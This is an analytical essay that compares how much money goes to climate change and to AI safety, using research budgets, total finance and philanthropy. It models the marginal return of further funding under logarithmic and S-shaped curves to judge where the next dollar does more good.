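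Estimates of climate spending in the exchange also differ widely. Starting from the World Bank's climate spending, Arepo guessed that explicit climate spending was probably below $180 billion a year. Climate Policy Initiative counted $2,008 billion for 2024, more than ten times as much, but only $140 billion of that came directly from governments. Arepo's guess is far too low for total finance but about right for public money.

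### The case for using neither

A foundation deciding where to give has good reason to distrust both ratios, because governments, companies and charities can't freely replace one another. For example, a charity can pay someone to criticise a government's policy, which the government is unlikely to do itself. Governments with nuclear weapons probably spend billions of dollars a year on preventing nuclear war, but 80,000 Hours puts philanthropic spending at roughly $57 million to $190 million in 2021. A donor who saw only the total would think the field was well funded, even though the work that only donors can fund was short of money.

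A donor who counts only philanthropic money must also count only the part of the problem that philanthropy can solve. Otherwise any problem that governments handle well would look neglected, because charities spend little on it.

Comparing philanthropy for climate and AI safety gives an unstable result. Coefficient Giving estimated climate philanthropy at roughly $9–15 billion in 2023. Its own grants for technical alignment and oversight, made when it was called Open Philanthropy, totalled about $12 million in 2024. The climate figure is 750 to 1,250 times the AI figure, though the AI figure leaves out other donors. Coefficient Giving has since granted $160 million to one new organisation, Resolution. Even spread over three years, that grant would be more than four times the 2024 total each year.

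Linsefors and Amber Dawn recommend looking at solutions instead of problems, since a crowded problem can contain a good solution that hardly anyone funds. They wrongly gave rainforest protection as an example of a neglected answer to climate change. A commenter, jackva, replied that almost nothing in climate philanthropy is as well funded as natural solutions. A better example is work to keep ice sheets and other parts of the climate system from collapsing, such as spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere or slowing the retreat of glaciers. In *Climate stabilization*, Segall and Margetts (2026) estimate that governance and advocacy on this subject receive less than $15 million a year worldwide. That figure leaves out scientific research, and both work for a non-profit that campaigns on the subject, so they have an interest in a low number.

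That $15 million is only slightly more than the roughly $11 million that governments give each year in grants explicitly for alignment. So a narrow enough area of climate work is about as neglected as a narrow area of AI work, though climate change as a whole gets thousands of times more money than AI safety. Another commenter under the same post warned against relying too heavily on such narrow comparisons, using a job interview at a biotech start-up as an example. The company had almost no competitors as a maker of one unusual type of sensor, but a great many as a maker of laboratory tests. A small solution inside a crowded field may also have few funders because others have considered and rejected it.

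tlevin, in *tlevin's quick takes*, would drop neglectedness for most decisions and ask directly what more money would achieve. The world spends over $2 trillion a year on scientific research, yet Open Philanthropy's science programme found room to support work on protein design that later won a Nobel Prize. Others replied that this shows only how broad "science" is, since every neglected field belongs to some larger field that isn't neglected. They also pointed out that a donor has to know whether somebody else would have paid. Polling the public about AI was a good thing to fund because nobody was doing it, and would have been a waste if several think tanks had already planned to.

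Estimating what an additional dollar would achieve is the right method where it can be done. Evaluators can do this for bed nets, and economists came close for energy start-ups near the cut-off for a grant. Nobody has managed it for alignment research, so people working on AI keep comparing budgets.

### Mixed purposes on both sides

Public energy research is not all climate research, and some of it supports fossil fuels. In the late 1990s, European governments paid for early design and testing of floating plants that liquefy natural gas at sea. The EU and the Japanese government later shared the financial risk of the first major project with companies. According to the IEA, such plants had no capacity ten years ago and should provide more than one-eighth of the world's capacity for liquefying gas by 2030. The agency presents this as a success for public research, and it is a success for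 energy security. But unless the gas replaces coal, the spending does nothing for the climate or makes warming worse.

Counting only the projects funded with the climate in mind would give too low a figure, because it would exclude much of the research on batteries. It is more sensible to discount the broader total, but nobody knows by how much.

The institutes need a discount too, because they brief ministers and run routine tests. On the assumptions used earlier for Britain, between 35% and 72.5% of an institute's budget pays for research. Suppose that only half of the $43 billion for low-emissions energy counts as climate effort, and apply the British range to the $110 million for all the institutes. The ratio then lies between 270 and 560:

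$21,500 million ÷ ($110 million × 0.725) ≈ 270

$21,500 million ÷ ($110 million × 0.35) ≈ 560

The original 500 is inside that range because one correction raises the figure and the other lowers it. Mixed purposes are a more serious problem for total finance, which includes electric cars, heat pumps and power stations, because these all meet everyday needs as well as helping the climate.

### What a logarithmic curve implies

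A ratio of budgets can guide giving only if we assume something about returns. On the logarithmic curve that 80,000 Hours favours, the benefit *B* is *k* ln *R*, where *R* is a field's spending, and the marginal return is *k*/*R*. The constant *k* is larger in a field where a given percentage increase in spending achieves more. If *k* is the same for energy research and AI safety, an extra dollar does about 500 times as much good in AI safety as in energy research.

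Cotton-Barratt explains why returns to research might be logarithmic. In his explanation, a field is a list of separate problems, with about as many that cost $1–10 million to solve as cost $10–100 million, and so on upwards, and the hard problems are no more valuable than the easy ones. Researchers who begin with the easiest get a certain benefit from the first group, then have to spend ten times as much to get the same benefit from the next. In one of his simulations, where researchers work on all the problems at once, the marginal return fell by a factor of about 4 as spending rose fivefold, rather than the factor of 5 that logarithmic returns would imply. This error is small compared with the effect of choosing whether to count research budgets or total finance.

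The table shows the advantage under three boundaries, assuming *k* is the same in both fields. The last row includes everything in both fields, in line with Arepo's argument.

| What counts | Climate or energy, $ billion | AI safety, $ billion | Advantage of AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| All climate finance, but only the AI safety institutes | 2,008 | 0.11 | 18,000 |
| Public research on both sides | 55 | 0.11 | 500 |
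| All climate finance and all of Alphabet's expenses | 2,008 | 203 | 10 |

Using everything each field has ever spent, instead of one year's budget, would raise the middle figure to about 1,900.

The table also assumes that the two problems matter equally. In the argument with Arepo, Shulman cited a 2022 survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of an extinction-level catastrophe from AI at 5%. For climate change, he used a study that projected 83 million excess deaths by 2100 if emissions follow their baseline path. A 5% chance of killing 8 billion people is 400 million expected deaths, and a 1% chance is 80 million. The two problems are therefore about equally important for someone who puts the AI risk at 1% and ignores future generations. If the risk is 0.1%, every advantage in the table has to be divided by ten.

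### How the advantage could disappear

Unequal tractability is one way the advantage could disappear. If the *k* for AI safety were a tenth of the *k* for climate, the advantage in the last row would be gone, and cancelling the one in the middle row would take a 500-fold gap. Lizka summarises an argument that gaps this large are rare. With logarithmic returns, a field that is ten times less tractable needs ten doublings of its budget, about a thousand times the money, to match the progress another field makes with one. A field 500 times less tractable would need 500 doublings, which is more money than could ever exist. This is the reasoning behind the rule of thumb that the tractability of most problems falls within a hundredfold range.

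The rule applies to problems that people can solve. Lizka warns against using it where an approach may not work at all, and doubts that any amount of technical alignment research could bring the danger from rogue AI close to zero. If there is only a 1% chance that today's methods will still work on much more capable systems, and the money otherwise achieves nothing, the expected benefit falls a hundredfold. The three advantages become 180, 5 and 0.1, so in the last row climate spending is ten times better. If some safety research also speeds up dangerous AI, the advantages shrink further.

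The curve may also have a different shape. Cotton-Barratt says the logarithmic rule can fail at the beginning and end of a field, and cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that found logarithmic growth in mature fields and square-root growth in new ones. The study counted first-rate contributors, which may be a poor measure of progress. If benefit in both fields grows with the square root of spending, the marginal return is *k*/(2√*R*) and the advantage is only the square root of the budget ratio, so 18,000 becomes 134, 500 becomes 22 and 10 becomes 3. In the middle row, AI safety would then lose its advantage if it were 22 times less tractable than energy research, which is well within the hundredfold range.

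With either curve the first dollar is the most valuable, which is doubtful for a very young field. Doubling the money for a new vaccine from $1 million to $2 million achieves almost nothing, because neither sum could get it to the public. Šimčikas (2020), in *A cause can be too neglected*, lists the costs of starting from nothing: the founders have no earlier research to build on, every employee is a beginner, and most people have never heard of the problem. Returns in such a field rise before they fall, and the curve of benefit looks like a stretched S. A simple equation with that shape is

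B = *R*² ÷ (*R*² + *M*²)

where *M* is the amount of spending that achieves half of the possible benefit. The marginal return is 2*RM*² ÷ (*R*² + *M*²)². The table applies it to the $55 billion for energy research and the $110 million for the institutes, assuming that complete success would be worth the same in both fields.

| Spending that achieves half the benefit | Better use of the next dollar |
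|---|---|
| $10 billion a year in both fields | AI safety, by 2 times |
| $30 billion a year in both fields | Energy research, by 26 times |
| $100 million in AI safety, $30 billion in energy | AI safety, by 700 times |

If *M* is the same for both fields, the advantage switches from one to the other when *M* reaches about $12 billion a year. No one can tell from budgets alone which row is right, because *R* is the same in all three.

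The last row is the most plausible for the kind of work governments fund now. Most researchers in the Alignment Project could do something useful with its average grant of £450,000. Energy research needs far more because it eventually requires building a plant. But testing whether a safety method works on the most capable AI models takes computing power on a company's scale, and if that is the work that matters, *M* could be in the billions.

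On a logarithmic curve, the cost of energy hardware does not change the estimated advantage of the next dollar. If every experiment costs *c* times as much, the benefit becomes *k* ln(*R*/*c*), which equals *k* ln *R* minus a constant, so the slope is still *k*/*R*. Because demonstrations are expensive, however, the ratio of 500 does not mean 500 times as much effort. On an S-shaped curve, expensive demonstrations matter a great deal, because they determine how much a field must spend before it makes progress.

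Donors may also value a small field because, as Donny Feng argues in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, money for a little-known cause can attract other funders, so the first grant leads to more work than it pays for. None of the curves includes that effect.

### Which question each measure answers

Climate finance is the right figure for judging whether the world spends enough on cutting emissions, or how much of the known solution it is already buying. It should also be counted when comparing how crowded the two fields are, provided that the AI total includes commercial work with a real effect on safety. Comparing climate finance with the institutes' budgets alone mainly shows that only the climate field has something to build.

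Public research budgets are a fairer basis than total finance for judging a government's priorities in funding new knowledge, but they are a weak guide to how much remains to be done about climate change or AI safety.

A foundation that wants to know whether anyone else will pay for a project should look first at that project's likely funders, then compare philanthropic spending across fields. To decide where the next dollar does the most good, a donor needs to know how important and tractable each problem is, and how the returns change as funding grows. A budget shows only how much funding a field has now.
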